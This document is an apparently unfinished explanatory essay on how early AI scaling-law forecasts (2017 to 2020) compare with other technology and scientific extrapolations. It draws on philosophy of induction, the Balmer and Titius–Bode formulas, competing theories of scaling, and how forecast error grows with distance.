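# Forecasting from Empirical Trends: The Record of Early AI Scaling Predictions and Other Technology Forecasts

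## Trend forecasts and the first scaling predictions

To make a trend forecast, an analyst fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond their range, a step called extrapolation. Other forecasts rest on a theory. An astronomer predicts an eclipse from the laws of motion, which explain why the Moon will pass in front of the Sun at that hour. An energy analyst who expects solar panels to cost less in ten years because their price has fallen for decades may have no such theory. The analyst relies on an empirical regularity, which is a pattern that people have found by measurement and that has held so far, whether or not anyone can explain it.

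Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have been an expensive test of this kind of reasoning. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Baidu, MIT and OpenAI measured how small models improved with more data, parameters and computing power, and found that the improvement followed smooth curves. They published the curves and proposed using them to predict the performance of much larger models.

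### Exponential trends and power laws

In an exponential trend, a quantity changes by a constant percentage per unit of time. Suppose a machine does 100 units of work a second, and each year's new machine does twice as much as the last: 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600. On ordinary graph paper the line bends upwards because the yearly gain also doubles. On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600, and the points form a straight line. A forecaster can extend that line with a ruler and read off 102,400 units a second for ten years after the first machine.

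A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Suppose an image-recognition program gets 50% of pictures wrong after training on 1,000 examples, and each tenfold increase in examples cuts the error rate by a fifth. The error rate is then 40% at 10,000 examples, 32% at 100,000 and 25.6% at a million. Both the input and the output change by ratios, so the points form a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. The slope of that line is the power law's exponent, which is about −0.1 in this example. Power laws of this sort have diminishing returns. The gains in the example shrink from 10 percentage points to 8 to 6.4, while each one requires ten times as many additional examples as the one before.

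### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers compute the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, one given a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30, and one predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. It is still the main measure of progress in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 2026, describes the company's primary measure of pretraining progress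 as remarkably constant over the years.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's main paper on the subject, gives a convenient rule for estimating it. Each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) requires about six operations per token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Researchers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so this model needs about 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

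A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its compute. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the typical form as L = αC^(−β), where L is the loss (less any part that no model could remove), C is an input such as compute, and α and β are numbers that come out of the fit. For training runs that divide their compute well, Kaplan and colleagues obtained

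L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

with C in petaflop/s-days. Putting numbers in gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop/s-day, 2.37 at ten, 2.11 at a hundred and 1.88 at a thousand. Every tenfold increase takes off about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the promise of scaling laws was that a laboratory could study a model cheaply at a small scale and extrapolate to a large one.

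### Trends in resources and trends in time

That formula relates loss to compute and contains no dates, so it can only forecast the loss that will follow if somebody uses a given amount of compute. It doesn't predict whether or when anybody will use that much. A trend that relates an outcome to time does give dates, but it rests on the unstated assumption that whatever has been driving the outcome will keep growing at the old rate.

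OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) illustrates the risk in that assumption. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year, compared with a doubling every two years under Moore's law. Better chips explained part of this growth, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the trend might well continue for several more years, but warned that past trends could not settle how long it would last. Two months later, Carey (2018), writing for the research group AI Impacts, objected that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI's own figures support the objection. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world's yearly hardware budget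 was a trillion, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. The gap was large in dollars, but if compute grew tenfold a year and prices did not fall, spending would close it in five to six years.

A trend's slope over time equals its slope against the resource multiplied by the resource's growth rate. Under the compute law above, loss falls by 11% a year if compute grows tenfold a year. If compute growth slows to a doubling each year, loss falls by only 3.4% a year. A plot of loss against time would then show a break in the trend, even though the scaling law had not changed.

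Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same reasoning to a measure of ability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system succeeds at 50% of the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its own spending, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend line. The result depends on their assumption that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. That assumption excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research without extra hardware, in which case the horizon could grow faster than its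 past trend.

Growth in resources also depends on supply and on developers' choices. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 news article in Transformer, reports that successive GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. The article attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A forecast of model size by date would have failed, but a forecast of loss at a given amount of compute would not have been affected, because it did not depend on how much compute OpenAI chose to buy.

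Conditional forecasts also rest on unstated assumptions, including that the larger model has much the same design as the small ones and that its builders tune it equally well. Calendar trends include the effect of new methods, which a scaling law fitted to one design leaves out.

### The predictions of 2017 to 2020

The early series of AI scaling predictions began at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported that error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better network designs reduced the error but didn't change the exponent of the power law. They suggested using such curves to project how much computation a desired accuracy would need. Two years later, in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness,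 Ardalani and Diamos (2019), all at Baidu, calculated that datasets would have to grow by a factor of 33 to 971, and models by a factor of 6.6 to 456, to pass human accuracy and reach targets set by experts in each field.

Also in September 2019, a group led from MIT put data and model size into a single formula. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wrote the error, once a model does better than guessing, as approximately

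an^(−α) + bm^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is a floor that no amount of either can remove. Because the terms add up, a shortage of data leaves an error that no increase in model size will cure. The purpose was explicitly predictive: fit the formula on small models and small datasets, then read off the error of large ones.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published separate power laws relating a language model's loss to its parameters, data and compute. In October, a largely overlapping team found that loss followed the same kind of curve, with a constant floor added, for images, video and mathematical problems (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*).

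Some extrapolations from those years were pessimistic. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) extrapolated the compute behind past gains on standard benchmarks and concluded that, if trends continued, deep learning would not reach the next targets without a fundamental redesign. Its estimates also depended heavily on the choice of curve. For a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition, a polynomial fit implied 10¹⁹ billion operations, while an exponential fit to the same data implied 10²⁷ billion, a hundred million times as many.

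The language-model predictions are a good test case mainly because they were made before the outcome was known. The largest model in the January 2020 paper had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI released GPT-3, which was far larger, only later that year. OpenAI was able to build the larger models itself. This would undermine a forecast that something will happen by a certain date, because a forecaster with money can make it come true. It is less of a problem for a forecast of loss at a given compute, because spending more increases the compute but does not by itself make the loss match the prediction.

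The case is also attractive because no accepted theory explained the curves. Theorists had derived power-law learning curves before 2017, but with exponents of −0.5 or −1, whereas Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data; at −0.35 it takes about seven times as much, and at −0.07 about 20,000 times. Theorists had predicted the shape of the curve but not its slope, and a forecaster needs both. Rosenfeld and colleagues left the explanation as an open question. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), theoretical interest in explaining the laws followed the measurements, and even then the analysis explained the power law but not the levelling-off at low error. Kaplan and colleagues likened their formulas to the ideal gas law, which holds for a gas regardless of most details of its molecules, and hoped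 that somebody would find the underlying mechanics. Until then, they wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted."

### Three separate claims

The early scaling papers make at least three claims, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong. People often remember the papers as a single prediction that bigger models would be better.

One prediction was that loss would keep falling smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of their trend lines bending at the largest scales they tested, but they expected the lines to level off eventually because text is never perfectly predictable. They also estimated where their formulas must fail. Their recipe for efficient training adds data slowly as compute grows, so at some scale the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two lines cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion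 parameters and a loss of 1.7, with the numbers uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised putting most of a compute budget into a larger model rather than more training data. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and training it on about twice as much data. Henighan and colleagues found nearly the same split in every domain they tried. Kaplan's paper acknowledged a conflicting earlier result from Baidu, where data had needed to grow faster than model size, although the Baidu team had been looking for the best model for each dataset and not for the best use of a fixed compute budget. Loss could fall along a smooth curve under either rule, so the smooth curve is not evidence that Kaplan's advice was right.

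The forecasters committed themselves to much less about what the models would be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, so a small improvement might come from slightly better punctuation or from a new ability to do arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better but left open whether lower loss would carry over to useful tasks. They compared it to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. Henighan and colleagues went somewhat further. When they retrained their image models to classify pictures, the larger ones kept making fewer mistakes even at sizes where the original loss had nearly stopped falling. They took this as a sign that performance on other tasks would also improve with scale, but gave no formula for which abilities would appear or at what loss.

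## Whether a forecast needs a theory behind it

Anyone who extends a curve that nobody can explain assumes that the future will resemble the past in one respect. David Hume asked what could justify such an assumption, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and concluded that no argument could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* (2006) presents his reasoning as a dilemma. Logic cannot prove that bread will keep nourishing people, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it will stop. The past success of such inferences cannot justify them either, because relying on that record already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

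Hume's problem of induction applies to forecasts that rest on a theory as much as to those that extend a trend. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse from the laws of motion assumes that those laws will continue to hold, and all the evidence for them also comes from the past.

Hans Reichenbach, writing in the 1930s, accepted that nobody could refute Hume but still defended induction. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, describes his defence as a pragmatic "vindication", which falls between attempts to justify induction and attempts to dissolve the problem. Under Reichenbach's rule, if 80 of the first 100 cases have had some property, a person posits that 80% will have it in the long run and corrects the figure as more cases arrive. If the frequency settles towards a limit, the rule will eventually come as close to that limit as anyone likes. If it never settles, no method could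 find a limit, so a person loses nothing by following the rule. *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism* (2021) refers to this as an epistemology of "blind posits", blind because the person making one has no estimate of the chance that it is right.

This guarantee is of little use to a forecaster, because it holds only in an endless run of cases and infinitely many other rules share it. A rule that added ten percentage points to every estimate until the millionth case, and nothing afterwards, would still produce estimates that converge. A technology trend is also a single series, not a frequency, so Reichenbach's reasoning applies more naturally to a collection of past trend forecasts, where the share that came within, say, 10% of the outcome is a frequency. A forecaster who relies on that share must still judge whether the current trend is of the same kind as those in the collection.

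### Many curves through the same points

Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if no one examined it before that date and it is blue. If the date is the start of 2030, every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but someone who believes the second expects mines to produce blue emeralds from 2030. Reichenbach's rule cannot settle the matter, because the observed frequency is 100% for both properties.

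An obvious objection to grue is that its definition includes a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the language one starts from. Someone who grew up with grue and its partner bleen (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need a date to define green. Goodman proposed that people keep projecting the terms they have projected successfully before, which he called entrenchment. This is circular as an answer to Hume, but it fairly describes what forecasters do when they plot data on logarithmic paper and look for straight lines, partly because that has worked before.

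The same trouble arises with numbers. Take again the machines that do 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units of work a second in successive years. Doubling fits all five, and so does this formula, where n is 1 for the first machine:

100 × (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24) / 24

For the sixth machine, the longer formula gives 3,100 and doubling gives 3,200. For the eleventh, the formula gives 38,600 and doubling gives 102,400. Doubling looks like the simpler rule, and a forecaster would usually be right to prefer it. But without its factor of 100, the longer formula gives the number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join n points on its edge and no three lines cross at the same point. Someone who counted the regions for one to five points and extrapolated by doubling would predict 32 regions for six points, but there are 31.

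Forecasters face a similar choice with scaling laws. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, loss falls towards zero as compute grows. An illustrative alternative with a floor of 0.9, L = 0.9 + 1.76 × C^(−0.084), stays within about 0.02 of theirs from one petaflop/s-day to a thousand. At a million petaflop/s-days, the alternative gives a loss of 1.45 and theirs gives 1.33, and the gap keeps widening. An experimenter would need very precise measurements at small scale to tell the two apart. A forecaster therefore needs something besides the measurements to choose between such curves.

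### Laws, trends and local facts

Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law, in his sense, is a universal statement that whenever certain conditions hold, a certain thing follows. A statement about a trend reports that something, such as the growth of a population, has been happening in a particular place over a particular period. Popper warned that a trend that had lasted for centuries could change within a decade. One can explain a trend by combining laws with the conditions in which they operate, but the trend then lasts only as long as the conditions do. Popper accused the historicists, who claimed to have found laws of historical development, of forgetting the conditions and treating trends as laws.

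By this test, the scaling formulas are more lawlike than trends over time, because anyone with the hardware can check them repeatedly. But they too hold only for a given kind of network and text.

Popper's advice is hard to apply to a pattern that nobody can explain, because nobody knows which conditions to watch. More fundamentally, a forecaster who believes that the conditions will persist is making an inductive inference, and Popper held that science does without induction. Critics such as Wesley Salmon replied that if a theory's past success gives no support to its predictions, it is unclear why anybody should base plans on a theory that has survived its tests.

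In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argued that local facts about a subject, rather than a general rule, justify inductive inferences about it. He compared the inference that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with the inference that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two have the same form, but only the inference about bismuth is good, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

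This account deals with grue better than entrenchment does. Emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, and nothing in chemistry depends on when somebody first looks at a stone. The account also explains when Reichenbach's rule works. Observed frequencies are a good guide to a roulette wheel because the wheel's construction keeps the chances steady. Hume's problem returns, however, because people learned the facts about elements and wheels by induction. Norton's response is that inductive inferences support one another, like the stones of an arch, and need no single foundation. A sceptic can object that the reasoning is still circular, however many inferences it includes. Norton developed the idea in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* and answered commentators on it in *Reply by the Author* in January 2026.

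Norton's account is the most useful of these to a forecaster because it distinguishes justifying an extrapolation from explaining the pattern. Chemists could rely on bismuth's melting point long before anyone could derive it from the behaviour of atoms. In 2020 the scaling researchers had some facts of this kind. Curves of the same shape had appeared in several domains, and changes in network design had mostly left the slopes unchanged. These facts gave them reason to expect that a model ten times larger would stay on the line, but much weaker reason to expect the same of a model a million times larger.

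### Two formulas found without a theory

Johann Balmer, who taught at a girls' school in Basel, published a formula in 1885 for the wavelengths of light that glowing hydrogen gives off. Anders Ångström had measured four lines in the visible spectrum. Balmer found that they fitted

λ = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4)

with the wavelength λ in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and m equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. The formula matched Ångström's measurements to about one part in 40,000. Setting m to 7 gives a fifth line at 3,969.7, which Balmer had never heard of. A physicist at the university, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that astronomers had already measured it, along with several more lines further into the ultraviolet, and these fitted as well. A slightly more general formula, with other squares in place of the 4, describes further series of lines that Friedrich Paschen and Theodore Lyman found early in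 the twentieth century. Niels Bohr explained the pattern with a model of the atom in 1913, 28 years after Balmer found it.

The Titius–Bode rule began in much the same way. Johann Titius noticed in 1766 that the distances of the planets from the Sun roughly follow a sequence, and Johann Bode popularized it from 1772. The rule gives each planet's distance, in units of the Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k, where k is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury's distance is just 0.4.

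| Body | Distance by the rule | Actual distance | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | ancient |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | ancient |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | ancient |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | ancient |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | ancient |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

William Herschel found Uranus close to the next place in the sequence, and Giuseppe Piazzi then found Ceres in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers came to trust the rule so much that John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both started from it when they calculated the position of an unseen planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus. The rule's predicted distance for that planet, Neptune, was 29% too large.

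Both formulas made successful predictions. By 1840, astronomers had found two bodies where the Titius–Bode rule put them. A careful person could still have noticed differences between the formulas. Balmer tuned one constant and chose some whole numbers, and the result fitted four lines almost perfectly. Titius needed two constants and a doubling, made an exception for Mercury, and left one place empty, all to fit six distances to within about 5%. Such a loose fit is not very surprising for a rule with so many adjustable parts.

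The evidence available in the two cases also differed. Chemists had known for 25 years that every sample of an element gives off the same spectral lines, so a formula that held for one tube of hydrogen would hold for all of them. Astronomers had only one planetary system, and nothing in Newton's mechanics required its distances to follow a sequence. In a 1998 study, Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems on a computer and found that those with reasonable gaps between the planets tended to fit rules of this kind about as well as our solar system does.

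These signs justified more confidence in Balmer's formula, but they did not prove it correct. Before hearing from Hagenbach, Balmer himself had wondered whether the formula might fail at the fifth line. Also, anyone who picks one famous success and one famous failure after the event can find some difference between them.

### Advance predictions and fits made afterwards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to accommodate it. Patrick Maher gave a well-known argument for this view. Suppose one person predicts the results of a hundred coin tosses, and the first 99 predictions are correct. Another person watches those 99 tosses, records the results, and then predicts the last one. Both lists fit all the evidence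 so far, but almost anyone would rather bet on the first person's prediction for the hundredth toss.

Scientists also act as if the difference matters. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, considers a scientist who passes off a fit to existing data as a prediction. Most people would regard this as cheating, presumably because the scientist is claiming more support for the theory than it has. The survey quotes a comparison with fabricating results.

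The case against predictivism is that the logical relation between a theory and a body of evidence is the same whichever came first. *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, which replies to Maher among others, denies that the order in time matters in itself. On a common version of this view, evidence used to set an adjustable constant in a theory cannot then test that constant, but any other evidence can, however old it is. The coin example fits this account too. Ninety-nine correct calls in advance are a sign that the person has some method, perhaps a rigged coin, but if we could inspect the method directly, we would learn nothing more from the timing.

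This seems right in principle, so a good fit can be substantial evidence. A formula with two constants that passes close to dozens of training runs had many chances to fail, even though every run was complete before anybody wrote the formula down. In practice, readers rarely see the curves that a forecaster tried and discarded, or the trends that a forecaster left out because they had already stopped holding. If a prediction was made in advance, readers know that it was not adjusted to fit the outcome, without having to trust the forecaster's account of the work.

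A prediction can also be about the past. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* defines prediction by what the predictor knows, so a claim about an event others have already observed can still count. Balmer's prediction of a fifth hydrogen line is a clear example, because he didn't know that astronomers had already measured it. In a backtest, forecasters try to recreate that ignorance by hiding the later data. This succeeds only in part if the person who chose the trend and the type of curve already knew roughly how things turned out.

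### Theories offered for scaling laws

Three months after OpenAI's main paper on scaling laws, its first author helped to write an explanation. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, supposed that the features which matter for a prediction vary in d independent directions. A model with N parameters can divide that d-dimensional space into about N cells and fit a simple function in each. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many of them. If the functions are straight-line pieces, the error within a cell shrinks as the square of its width, and the loss, which behaves like squared error, shrinks as the fourth power. Together these steps give

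L ∝ N^(−4/d)

with 4/d as a minimum for the steepness, because data with some special structure may be easier to learn.

The theory worked well when Sharma and Kaplan controlled d by training small networks to imitate other networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The exponents were close to 4/d for the dimension d they measured. The theory fit language models less well. Kaplan's earlier work had put the exponent for model size at 0.076, which corresponds to a dimension of about 53, but measurements inside a version of GPT-2 gave a dimension of at least 90, so 4/d is at most 0.044. A forecaster who used 0.044 would expect ten times the parameters to cut the loss by 10%, while the measured exponent implies 16%. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledged the mismatch and did not know its cause. Measurements from the model's first attention layer gave dimensions between about 50 and 80, which match the exponent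 much better, but they did not rely on these because they doubted that this layer showed the relevant dimension.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Bahri, Dyer, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues, extended the argument to the amount of data and found a case where theory alone fixes the exponent. If one resource stays finite while the other becomes very large, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/x, where x is the amount of data or the width of the network. The exponent is 1 whatever the data are like, but this result describes only how quickly the gains run out once the other resource is limiting the model. When the growing resource is the scarce one, the exponent depends on the data, again in proportion to 1/d, though Bahri and colleagues called this relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*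 (2024) disputes that these are separate regimes, at least in the linear models it analyses. In its account, the loss always scales with the data-dependent exponent in the scarce resource and with an exponent of 1 in the plentiful one.

A different family of theories starts from how often a model needs each thing it could learn. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assumed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and that a model learns the pieces it needs most often first. If the share of predictions that depend on the kth most often needed piece is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after the model has learned n pieces, the remaining loss is the sum over all the rarer ones, which is proportional to n^(−α). If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, the loss is a power law in model size with exponent α. If the model needs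 a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, the exponent for data is α/(α+1). In an artificial task with 500 subtasks, the networks learned individual subtasks abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 from six models in the open Pythia family, leaving out a seventh that did not fit, and inferred that the frequencies of the pieces should fall with a slope of −1.083. They then tried to find the pieces in the smallest model by grouping 10,000 of its predictions according to how similarly each would change the model's parameters. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The two slopes agree only loosely. A slope of −1.24 implies a loss exponent of 0.24, at which ten times the parameters would remove 42% of the reducible loss instead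 of 17%. A forecast would also have to predict the loss curve from the frequencies, whereas they derived the expected slope from a loss curve they had already measured.

Related work has made this kind of model more general without closing that gap. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same pair of exponents as a limiting case of a broader model of how data cluster. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved a toy language model that predicts each word from the one before it, and derived its scaling from word frequencies and the model's width. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text, but a model that uses only the previous word is far simpler than GPT-3. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at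 least three distinct explanations of scaling laws and described their causes as "poorly understood".

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closest to fixing a slope before measuring it. Words give clues about later words, and the clues get weaker with distance. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P, so the model can only make use of tokens up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Suppose also that the uncertainty which extra context could still remove falls as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

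L − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

where L∞ is the floor. For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, they measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles the same calculation gives 0.141. Both agree with the curves they obtained by training small models, and they adjusted nothing to improve the match. One reservation is that nobody can measure γ by counting words, because the number of possible contexts is too large. They estimated it from trained models, so a forecaster would have to train at least one good model first. They also tested the theory only where models use a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial systems take in more than 100,000.

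Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the slope comes from features that nearly all current language models share, not from the text. The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities makes the loss fall as the inverse cube root of training time, and hence of the amount of data. Packing more concepts into a network than it has dimensions contributes an error proportional to 1/width, and averaging over similar layers contributes one proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so both errors fall as N^(−1/3) when width and depth grow in proportion. Splitting compute evenly between parameters and data then gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute. This exponent applies only to the loss above the floor, so it isn't comparable with the 0.050 in Kaplan's formula, which has no floor.

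The predicted cube-root exponent for data, about 0.33, lies between two estimates from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models, 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later reanalysis. Both estimates predate the theory, but the theory permits only one exponent, so it could not easily have been adjusted to match them. A forecaster also needs the constants in front of each term, which still have to be fitted to data.

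These two theories of 2026 give different forecasts. Ten times as much data would remove 35% of the reducible loss with TinyStories' exponent of 0.185, and 54% with an exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right at different stages, with the text setting a shallow slope early in training and the generic mechanisms setting a steeper one later. If so, an extrapolation from the early stage would be too pessimistic. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a change in the other direction. In models of 14 million to 472 million parameters, progress slows abruptly early in training, when improving the predictions for some tokens starts to make others worse. Larger models generally reach this point at a lower loss and improve faster after it. The paper measures these slopes without deriving them, but its account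 raises the possibility that a new training method could reduce the conflict between tokens and shift the whole curve.

Theories of scaling explain why a scaling curve should end better than they predict when. None of them gives a value for the lowest loss that the unpredictability of text allows. Sharma and Kaplan derived that the largest model still on the power law should grow exponentially with d, the intrinsic dimension of the data. That would explain why the language curves have run unusually long, but it doesn't give the model size at which they would end. In the model that Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) present in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, performance levels off because the power law in the data's statistics has a limited range. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, make the same point about a finite list of features, where the power law stops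 once the model has seen the last one. Forecasting from either result would require measuring how far the pattern extends in ordinary text.

In the Wikipedia articles that Cagnetta and colleagues studied, correlations fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it. If their theory is right, the slope of the loss curve should change once there is enough data for the model to use context from beyond that distance. This prediction gives the kind of warning that Popper's analysis requires and that a curve alone cannot provide, because it specifies a condition and what should happen when that condition changes. The theories disagree about the effect of a shortage of text, however. Cagnetta and colleagues hold that a model needs more text to use more distant context, whereas Liu and Gore expect further training on the same text to keep lowering the loss, provided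 the text is good and varied enough.

### Which scaling claims could prove false

Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, apply this standard to two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis, as they call it, is that loss falls as a power law of compute. It is falsifiable, since the loss might stop falling, but they consider it uninteresting unless lower loss brings greater ability. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that this is not falsifiable in its present form, because it defines the abilities as unpredictable, so nobody has to state which ones will appear or at what scale.

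The weak hypothesis needs more care than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give it. A researcher who sees the loss flatten can add a floor to the formula, or blame poor tuning, and keep the power law, so the claim is testable only if someone states the exponent, the range and the permitted error in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do give a range for the exponent, 0.1 to 0.35, but Kaplan's exponent for compute is 0.050. Read literally, their version had already failed in 2020, although the curves behind it fit the data well. They also call the hypothesis uninteresting, which is odd because they point out that engineers use it to choose the size of a model and its training data before paying for the full run.

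Their criticism of the strong hypothesis is sound, though limited. "Some new ability will appear at some larger scale" is an existence claim, so no finite number of models without a new ability could refute it, though a single example would confirm it. They add that an apparent jump may come from the choice of metric, since a score that gives no credit for partly correct answers can rise suddenly while the underlying error rate falls gradually. They also doubt that tests designed for humans measure the same thing in a language model.

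The remedy is to make narrower claims, and Michaud and colleagues had already sketched one. If a model learns skills in order of how often they help, anyone who could estimate how often a skill is useful in the training text could forecast roughly when a larger model would learn it. Such a forecast could be proved wrong, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the frequencies. When Michaud and colleagues tried their grouping method on the artificial task, it gave a slope of about −1.1, although they had set the slope at −1.4. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their hypotheses, tests and planned analyses before running an experiment, which requires no theory of skills.

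## How forecast error grows with distance

A forecaster who registers a prediction in advance also has to say how much error to allow before the prediction counts as wrong. That margin should widen the further the forecast extends beyond the data, at a rate that depends mainly on whether random shocks to the series fade or accumulate.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

Take a technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage a year, and let y be the natural logarithm of the cost, so that the trend is a straight line. The traditional way to fit such a trend treats the line as fixed and each departure from it as separate noise:

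y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here μ is the slope, which is negative when the cost is falling, and e(t) is the noise in year t. If a shortage pushes the cost 20% above the line this year, the model predicts that next year's cost will be back on the line. A forecaster who knew the line exactly would make errors of the same size one year ahead and twenty years ahead. If the line has to be estimated from 38 yearly observations, the textbook formula for a fitted line gives a typical error ten years ahead that is only about 10% larger than the ordinary scatter around the line.

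A random walk with drift treats the same shortage differently:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, the cost changes from last year's level by an average step μ (the drift) plus a new shock n(t). A shortage that raises this year's cost by 20% also raises the expected cost in every later year by 20%, because the cost does not tend to return to its old path. Upward and downward shocks partly cancel, so their typical total grows as the square root of the number of years. It is five times as large after 25 years as after one.

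Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue for modeling technology costs as a random walk. Most of their cost series were too short for the standard statistical test to distinguish the two models, so they compared forecasts instead. The random walk did better on average, especially a few years ahead. It is also plausible that shocks accumulate, since a factory that finds a cheaper process can keep using it in later years.

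### The error of a random-walk forecast

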